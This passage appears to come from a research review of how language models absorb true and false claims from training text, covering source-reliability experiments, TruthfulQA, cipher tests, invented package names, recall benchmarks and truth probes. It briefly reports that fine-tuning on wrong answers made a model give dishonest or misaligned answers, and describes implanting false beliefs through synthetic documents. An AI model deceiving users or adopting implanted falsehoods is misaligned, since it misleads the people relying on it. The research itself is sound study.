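Consistent errors went unfiltered under most of the rules tested, but the table experiment also produced an exception. With one entry in the table, the false system is a single consistent rule, so the correct answer should have had no advantage, yet it held 55.6%. That rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct. Nobody has shown whether this explains the result.

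The share did depend on whether a model could predict the error. For this test, Krestnikov used larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and varied only the method for choosing each error in the corpus. In one condition, the choice was random. In another, it followed a pattern that a model can learn, because each error depended on the last digit of a number in the problem. If that digit was 3, for example, the answer might always be 7 too high.

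| How the corpus chose the error | Summed share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| By two or three digits added together | 47.6–49.2% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.3–50.7% |
| No errors in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

Making the choice of error learnable lowered the correct answer's share from about 5 points above the null to about 7 below. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular error the corpus had used, with a share of 65.1% against it at 474 million parameters. Its overall share fell below 50% because of the probability on the other possible errors. The models may therefore just have become less certain of the arithmetic, rather than coming to favor the false system. Krestnikov saved only ratios and deleted the weights, so these two explanations can't be separated now.

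### Writing style as a tie-breaker

These mathematics solutions all looked alike, unlike real sources. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues wrote contradictory claims in different styles. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting sets of details, each consisting of a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. For each person, five newspaper-style biographies gave one set, and five novel-style biographies gave the other. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on all of these biographies.

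Both sets of details occurred equally often, so a model that ignored style should have favoured each about half the time. In tests with short, plain statements, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability 63.9% of the time. This share was 80.1% for birth dates and 55.0% for employers. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and social media posts did about as badly as novels. The model favoured details from correctly spelled text over those from poorly spelled text on 59.5% of statements.

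Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel to check whether models preferred newspaper details only because plain statements resemble newspaper prose more than a novel. Models still preferred the newspaper details for 64.8% of the rewritten statements. The preference for newspapers over social media was also stronger in larger Pythia models, and it appeared in two Chinese models trained on translated biographies.

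None of the details were true, so the experiment measured a preference for style, not for accuracy. An error in a newspaper-style article would get the same benefit. The effect is also modest, and *Believe It or Not* reported even weaker results for credible-looking documents. Both findings could hold if style matters mainly when two versions are equally common and the model has no earlier knowledge of the subject.

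### New sources that agree or disagree with other text

To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues made up two groups of newspaper names, A and B, with no reputation. They began biographies with "According to" and one of the names. The training text covered two sets of people.

People in the evidence set each had one biography from a group A newspaper, a contradictory one from a group B newspaper and several more with no source. The researchers controlled how many of the unsourced biographies agreed with each side. People in the test set had only two biographies, one from each group, and nothing else in the training text showed which was right.

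When the unsourced biographies in the evidence set were evenly divided, the model favoured neither group on the test set. As more of them agreed with group A, the model more often favoured group A's details about people whom no other text mentioned. It had learned which newspapers tended to agree with the other texts and applied that to new cases. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference took about ten passes through the training text to develop fully.

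The model also learned a cue based on numbers rather than names. In this version, every biography cited *Global News*, and those citing volumes numbered below 1,000 agreed with the other text more often than those citing later volumes. The model had to compare volume numbers to learn this pattern.

The same method could undo the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared after training on extra biographies that supported the newspapers and the novels equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels.

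A source's agreement with other text is a reasonable guide to its reliability when most of that text is right. But if most of the text repeats a misconception, a source that repeats it looks reliable and a guideline that corrects it looks like an outlier. Li and colleagues did not test this case with real claims, but their set-up does not require the majority to be correct.

### Learning which tags to rely on

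In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a source's past reliability changes how much a model later learns from it. They used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Short definitions linked each alias to a name, and every definition began with a random string, called a tag. For example, in the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias.

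The first round of fine-tuning mixed definitions of aliases, each with one of two tags, with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". The second round contained only new definitions, with no questions that could show whether they were right. A third of these had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a new tag.

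The model afterwards answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Favoring definitions with the reliable tag gave no advantage in the second round of training, where the loss was practically identical for both tags.

A tag's good record could even outweigh direct evidence. In one variation, the tags marked reliability correctly 95% of the time, so a few definitions tagged reliable contradicted the answers. The model absorbed those false definitions more than true ones tagged unreliable. Even when the definitions tagged unreliable were always wrong, the model absorbed them to some extent, which slightly reduced its accuracy.

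When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with the brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and it didn't happen when they combined the two rounds into one. The main effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

When a definition had the reliable tag, the weight change that made it more probable in training was more similar to the change that made the matching answers more probable. The researchers measured this similarity directly, and their best guess is that it explains why learning the definition helped with the answers. What produces the similarity remains unclear.

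### Source labels during pretraining

Both of these early results were published in 2024 and based on fine-tuning. Work from 2025 added labels during pretraining, mostly to make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared three kinds of label placed before each document. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of a standard model trained on 100 billion. The other two kinds, educational quality scores and topic and format labels, made no noticeable difference.

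*Beyond URLs* (2025) suggests that the quality labels that seemed useless were too coarse. Finely graded quality scores and detailed topic labels sped up training, while coarse versions had no noticeable effect. Combining two useful kinds of label brought no further gain.

Training with labels can also make a model perform worse. Gao and colleagues found that models trained only on text with web addresses did worse when used without them, so they left the addresses out of the last 10% of training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, whose hidden structure the researchers knew, to find a reason. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but this disadvantage disappeared with longer prompts. This matters in practice because questions to a chatbot are often short and carry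 no label.

All of this research measures training speed and general performance. A label that improves both may still have no effect on which of two contradictory claims a model keeps. *Believe It or Not* comes closest to testing this. It added a notice to the top of each synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the implanted belief only when the claim was egregiously false, and models still learned the more plausible claims.

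When asked whether documents with the notice were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false, but this did little to limit what they learned from them in training. An instruction in the documents to pretend that the claim was true worked much better. Training then no longer implanted the claim effectively, and the model's ordinary answers stayed the same. A label such as "retracted" may therefore be less useful in training text than one would hope, though a real corpus would also contain the correction, which these documents lacked.

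### A small dose of medical misinformation

In the experiments so far, each false claim made up a large share of the text on its subject. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested a much smaller amount of misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data in that study, that harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

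Frequency matching depends on a claim's share of the text within a context, so even this little text can matter. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, including one million tokens of false text about a drug and two million tokens of sound text about it. The false text is 0.001% of the corpus but a third of its text about the drug. This may also explain why the benchmark scores didn't change, since general tests include few questions about any one drug. The effect was modest, and the prompts were adversarial, so we can't infer from it how often an ordinary patient would get a harmful answer.

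According to Artsi and colleagues, about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

Alber and colleagues also tested whether harmful answers could be caught by checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 85.7%. Unlike the benchmarks, the graph provides an outside standard for individual medical claims, but only for relations it contains.

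### Switching between true and true-sounding answers

A model's treatment of true and plausible claims can also change during a single training run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The mix of training text stayed the same throughout, so a change in the mix cannot explain differences between checkpoints.

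In their test, the prompt began with obviously true or false claims, each correctly labeled, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", which was marked false. The model then had to label claims whose plausibility didn't match their truth. Some were surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and others were common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

Accuracy fluctuated during training. At some checkpoints the models tended to pick what was true, at nearby ones what sounded true, and later they switched back. The paper's sharpest swings come from a different test, in which the answers to a series of sums happened to go up by one each time. There the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ten common datasets were stable over the same run, so the models had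 not become worse at everything.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some ordinary explanations for the swings. One more training step hardly changed the probabilities, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings on the arithmetic test but did not remove them. They suggest that shallow and more general ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training text affects which prevails. In a small follow-up, they could steer the 32-billion-parameter model in either direction by selecting text that had favoured one or the other. They did this only for the arithmetic test, so it is unknown whether selected text would also keep a model favouring true claims.

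The test of truth is also ambiguous. If all the examples are obvious, they fit "label what is true" and "label what sounds true" equally well. A model that fails may have learned that frogs are amphibians but applied the second rule. A preference measured at one checkpoint may also be gone at the next, which is a problem for any training experiment that tests only the final model.

### From experiments to commercial models

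The effect of model size is hard to judge because it differs between results. The preference for newspaper style and the effect of reliable tags both grew in larger models. Krestnikov's summed share for random errors stayed at around 55–57% from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. That share may also depend on the network's design, as an older GPT-2 design with 413 million parameters reached only 51.2%. Current commercial models are far larger than any of these.

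Using invented facts also limits what these experiments can show. A fictional person's birthday has no connection to anything else, so only the claim's source or frequency can affect whether a model favours it. Real misconceptions often conflict with other training text. The claim that antibiotics cure colds, for example, conflicts with pages explaining that colds are viral and that antibiotics act on bacteria. Those connections might help a model favour the verified claim, but the misconception might also have supporting text, and experiments with isolated facts can't show which matters more.

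Fine-tuning is also a doubtful substitute for pretraining. Li and colleagues say they did not test their explanation in pretraining because of the cost. A model already has knowledge before fine-tuning, and the new text may change its answers without replacing that knowledge. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the true answers. The question format could therefore determine whether an experiment finds that a model favors the true claim or the false one.

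As the wrong mathematics answers used in training became more absurd, the share of dishonest, harmful or otherwise misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In a further experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed the outcomes of 12 recent events. Some training sets contained instructions to assert the false outcome, and others described a world in which it had happened. A probe, which reads a signal from inside the model, indicated that the coherent description displaced the true fact more thoroughly than the instruction did.

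## Tests where the likely answer is wrong

Outsiders can't count how often each version of a claim appears in the training text of most commercial models. Researchers instead give models tasks in which the familiar answer is wrong, or ask about both common and rarely recorded facts, and compare where the models make mistakes.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without trying these on the model first. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles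 a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Arithmetic mistakes, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for the product of 1,241 and 123, don't qualify. They should become rarer as a model fits its training text more closely, while imitative falsehoods should become more common. Lin and colleagues did not count how often each false answer occurred in the training text, so they relied partly on judgement to decide which answers met the definition.

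An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted too. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. When answers also had to be informative, the model scored 21% and the person 87%.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters answered only that you smash a mirror, while the version with 175 billion parameters answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Frequency matching would explain this, since a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the superstitions in it.

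Larger models still did worse when they had to choose among fixed answers, where small models couldn't gain from giving vaguer ones. The same trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, an open family of models that wasn't used to filter the questions. This makes it less likely that the filtering created the trend by selecting questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong for some unrelated reason, such as odd phrasing. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family. They couldn't rule out subtler weaknesses in how the models handled the questions, but imitation seems the best explanation for most of the pattern.

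### Why TruthfulQA has lost its force

The trend did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by the benchmark's creators, reports that by then the highest-scoring models were often the most capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Models with only pretraining scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement.

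However, scores also seemed to rise with size among the pretrained models, which is harder to reconcile with the 2021 explanation. Perhaps larger models are better at inferring from a question what kind of writer would answer it, as in the earlier example of forums and guidelines, but the post does not test this.

High scores are also hard to interpret now. In the original multiple-choice version, the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could rule them out without knowing the answer. The creators found little sign that models had exploited this, but they still released a new version with one right and one wrong answer per question.

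The wording of the answers in that version also gives clues to which are right. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including its length and the number of negations. Without the question, it labelled answers as right or wrong with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the count of negations was removed, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Some of the link between negation and correctness is inherent in the subject, because the right response to a misconception is often that something does *not* happen.

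A language model can get more out of the answers. Namjoo and colleagues cite *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) for a model with 4 billion parameters that reached 83% after fine-tuning on the answer choices alone. (This isn't all guesswork from style, since a model may recognise a false statement without the question.)

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that had the strongest clues to the right answer, leaving 476 of 790. Their classifier's score fell to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models changed little, so the clues probably hadn't distorted comparisons between them much.

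Differences in wording between true and false answers mattered more for systems trained on TruthfulQA. In one test, a language model produced 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the wording typical of a true one. A classifier using the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in 27% of these pairs after training on the full dataset, and in 45% after training on the reduced set.

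The original free-answer test avoids the problem of clues in the options. But *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the test's automatic judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, is now deprecated. Outside researchers who checked samples of the questions disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, although some of those disagreements were probably the researchers' own mistakes. The questions have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have learned the answers from its training text. TruthfulQA remains good evidence about the models of 2021, but a high score today is weak evidence of how a model would handle a misconception that isn't on the list.

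### A cipher with probable and improbable answers

When a model repeats a misconception, it may never have learned the right answer. Ciphers largely avoid this problem, because the right answer follows from a rule that works equally well for any sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". Decoding it means moving each letter back 13 places.

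In one test, GPT-4 had to decode three sets of sentences. The most probable came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" In the middle set, some words were replaced with unlikely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The least probable set contained these altered sentences with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences correctly, but only 13% of the least probable.

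McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why. The probability of an output, given the coded input, is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the coded letters fit a candidate sentence, and the second how common that sentence is as a piece of text. If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every sentence except the right one, and the second would make no difference. But a model that is slightly unsure of the letters has several candidates left. Suppose the letters fit the right sentence ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common. The wrong sentence then comes out ten times more probable. (A model need not calculate the two factors separately for this to describe its behaviour.)

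In one example of a common kind of mistake, GPT-4 took a coded sentence saying that something "was not exactly planned from the beginning" and decoded it as a warning that "we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

The effect also appeared when GPT-4 reversed lists of words. Its accuracy was 97% when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It decoded rot-13, which people use online to hide spoilers, much better than a cipher with a shift of two, which is about 60 times rarer in web text. McCoy and colleagues mostly used prompts that did not ask for step-by-step work, and they claim only that improbable cases are harder for models, not impossible.

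Reasoning helps, but it did not remove the effect in the first model tested, OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats some of the tests with o1 and reports that its accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable.

o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, until the tasks got harder. For instance, it sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order only when all the words began with the same letter. It also formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than it did for first letters. A near-perfect score can therefore hide some remaining sensitivity to probability.

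Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar gap with GPT-4o. When letters were shifted by three places, the model decoded every text made of ordinary words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. They think it had memorised the coded forms of some ordinary words. When they asked it for a table of which letter stood for which, the table was correct for both kinds of text, so the model could apparently produce the rule but not apply it reliably.

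This comparison is less well controlled than McCoy and colleagues' tests, which matched replacement words by length in both letters and tokens. Nonsense words probably split into more tokens than ordinary ones, which could in itself make them harder. A repeat with today's models would also need more difficult tasks, so that the models still make some errors.

### Reasoning against priors

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in questions that, unlike ciphers, require facts about the world. Each of their 2,925 Scientist QA questions names two similar scientists and gives a biography that broadly fits both, followed by a fact that rules one of them out.

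One example is a question about which physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. If the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, the answer is Fermi. But a model may choose Einstein because he is so closely associated with relativity, in effect ignoring the "not".

Hu and colleagues also asked two separate questions to check whether the models knew the deciding facts about the two scientists. The models had no web search or other tools.

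| Model | Reasoning setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 37.23% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 45% |

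In most of these settings, more than half of the errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both factual checks correctly. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings made no errors. The models could compare two profiles in front of them, but they often failed to recall and apply the same facts from memory. (Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may flatter it.)

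A companion set of 500 everyday choices includes the deciding information in the prompt. The motivating example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Driving is correct because the car has to get there, but the short distance suggests walking. Error rates on this set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

These results are good evidence that models sometimes fail to use what they know. They are weaker evidence that frequency in the training text causes these failures, because Hu and colleagues had no access to that text. They prove that a model takes a shortcut if the shortcut is sufficiently more common in training than the correct route, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two.

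The only rough measure of frequency was the scientists' fame. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of the questions. If the models favored the more frequent name, they should have made more errors on those questions than on the others, but they made fewer in every setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a particular award or institution. That is plausible, but it would need a separate test.

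### Accuracy on common and rare facts

Models know more about widely documented subjects, although they don't simply choose the more famous name. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how knowledge varies with documentation in models with public training data. They used software that identifies the people, places and things in a text to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer.

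BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with 10 such documents and more than 55% with 10,000. Accuracy rose by an average of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, so each additional document added less than the one before.

To check whether well-documented facts are simply easier, Kandpal and colleagues retrained a smaller model without some of the documents. Its accuracy fell on the questions those documents had covered. The count of relevant documents is approximate, because a document can mention both Marie Curie and Warsaw without saying that she was born there.

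In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) used Wikipedia page views as a substitute for counting how often a subject appears in training text. They wrote about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation. Models did better on more popular subjects, and larger models improved mainly on those. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a much larger GPT-3 model scored only 19%. The lower bound on errors from the singleton rate concerns even rarer facts, which the training text may not include at all.

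Scientist QA offers some newer evidence. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame using the length of the person's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. When at least one of the two scientists in a question was in the top 1% for fame, the error rate was lower in all eight settings. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, it was 5.1% on these questions and 10.9% on the rest. The direction matches the earlier results, but without document counts these results can't show whether the slope has flattened since BLOOM.

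### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry. Registries make it easy to test whether models invent package names, because researchers can check whether a name is listed at a given moment. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the prompts from a 2024 study, which requested Python or JavaScript code, and collected 199,840 responses.

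He then checked the package names against the live registries. A name counted as nonexistent only if two different look-up methods failed to find it on two occasions at least 12 hours apart. Names registered only after a model produced them also counted as invented.

The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best rate did not improve in two years. Open models did catch up, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new group.

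The comparison with 2024 is only approximate. Churilov first used the older study's static lists of package names, then switched to live checks and better filters, which lowered the new rates by about a fifth. If the 2024 rates were also too high, the newer models compare even less favourably.

Counting by response instead of by mention changes the models' ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention, but only 2.15% of its responses contained one, the lowest share of the five models. This is mainly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a response without code rarely names a package.

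The five models had 104 invented names in common, which suggests that they learned similar naming patterns and that the invented names are plausible package names. Shared inventions are also a security risk, because an attacker can register one with malicious code and wait for programmers to install it. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, whether or not Churilov's list had made them public. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously been used for malware.

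Users can also supply the false name themselves. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 requests, most impossible to fulfil. Some requests were for algorithms that mathematicians have proved impossible, and others had contradictory requirements. On these two kinds, models with up to 7 billion parameters produced ungrounded code 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. On requests involving packages and features that sounded real but didn't exist, the rates were 88% and 61%.

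Textbooks explain why some algorithms are impossible, but hardly anyone writes that a particular software package does not exist. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, models correctly handled misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but made something up 94% of the time when the name was fictional and correctly spelled. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, which suggests they could follow instructions. The researchers designed the requests to mislead, so these rates don't apply to everyday programming.

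### Current scores on factual recall

SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience test how many facts models can recall without looking them up. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is Google's set of 1,000 short questions, based on SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues used in their scoring experiment. It corrects the original's wrong reference answers and uneven choice of topics. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers facts from economically important fields.

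Their scores have different denominators:

- **Accuracy** is the number of right answers divided by all questions.
- **The F1 score**, which Google uses for SimpleQA Verified, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right.
- **The Omniscience Index** is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.
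- **The hallucination rate** on AA-Omniscience is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined.

Three imaginary models, each answering 100 questions, show how much this matters:

| Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | F1 score | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 | 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 62.5 | 40 | 20% |
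| 5 | 1 | 94 | 5% | 9 | 4 | 1% |

The model in the top row has the highest accuracy, even though it never answers "I don't know." The model in the bottom row has by far the lowest hallucination rate but is nearly useless.

On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, a figure that is now a year old. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score was 55.6. If that came from a comparable run, the model attempted about 96% of the questions and got more than 40% of the whole set wrong. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports accuracy instead of F1 because accuracy is easier to interpret. Epoch AI suspects that the questions were in Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data.

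When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had an index above zero, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Models reached similar positions in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at launch to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's places mainly to high accuracy.

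Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index on Artificial Analysis's current board, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its index is 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, and declined or only partly answered about 10%. So it gave wrong answers to about 69% of the questions it did not get right.

That is still an improvement on GPT-5.5, which led an older Artificial Analysis board in accuracy with 57% and had an index of 20. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon isn't among the current top three for accuracy, so its accuracy can't be much above 66%. It would then have given wrong answers to at most about 12% of all questions, and its hallucination rate would be roughly 35% or less.

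A model with little knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on another earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, evidently because it declined nearly every question it could not answer.

Someone who gets an answer from one of these models may care more about how likely it is to be right, which none of the three Omniscience scores measures directly. Counting only right and wrong answers, about 76% of Fable 5.1's answers were right, as were at least 85% or so of Gemini 4 Carbon's, on questions that Artificial Analysis chose to be difficult.

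## Measurements of truth inside the model

A wrong answer is weak evidence about what a model has stored. In the Scientist QA tests, models often chose the wrong scientist even though they had stored both deciding facts. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead check whether its internal calculations contain a signal for truth separate from how likely a sentence is. Most of this work uses fairly small open models, because outsiders can't inspect commercial ones.

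### How a linear probe works

At each layer of a transformer, every token has an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that feeds into the next layer. To build a probe, researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model and record the activation at each statement's last token, where information from all the earlier words is available. They then look for a direction in this space of numbers that separates the true statements from the false ones.

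The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the probe uses the first number and ignores the second. The probe classifies a new statement as true if its first number is above 2, halfway between the averages.

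A probe is best tested on a new topic. If a probe fitted to statements about cities also separates true from false statements about animals, it has found something more general than geography. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### A search without labels

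Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that needs no labels, because people can't always tell which answers are right. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". It subtracts the average activation of each version, so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't dominate, and fits a probe that turns activations into probabilities. With p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the fit minimises

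(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises a probe that assigns a probability of 0.5 to everything. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

Over five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this result comes from one model. Several of the datasets also consisted of questions about whether a review was positive or what an article was about, which have little to do with verified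 facts.

### Truth and likely text

Likely sentences are often true, so a probe could score well by detecting likelihood alone. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although the resulting sentence is false. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.95 for statements about what Spanish words mean and −0.89 for negated statements of the same kind.

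As a control, the researchers fitted a second probe to text with no factual content, in which the last token was either the most likely one or the 100th most likely. This likelihood probe worked on the plain Spanish statements but did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false. Probes for truth carried over between very different subjects. In the two larger models, truth probes fitted only to number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the plain Spanish statements. The models therefore held information about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

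Marks and Tegmark also added the truth direction to the activations of false statements to test whether the model would label them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The direction from likely text scored 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth. This may be because truth and likelihood nearly coincide for the Spanish statements used in the test, but Marks and Tegmark list the reason among the questions they could not answer.

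Likelihood also affects how clear the truth signal is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, and trained new probes on each altered set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUC started at 0.96 or more on simple statements and fell as the wording became less probable to the model. On a set of exam questions, the AUC fell even for questions the model answered correctly. So a truth signal can be distinct from likelihood but still be readable mainly in familiar phrasing.

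### Truth or common belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier type of probe for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probe labelled 83% of scientific statements correctly but only 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Training it on other negated statements raised the second figure to 53%. Contrast-consistent search reached at most 57% accuracy, usually because it had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

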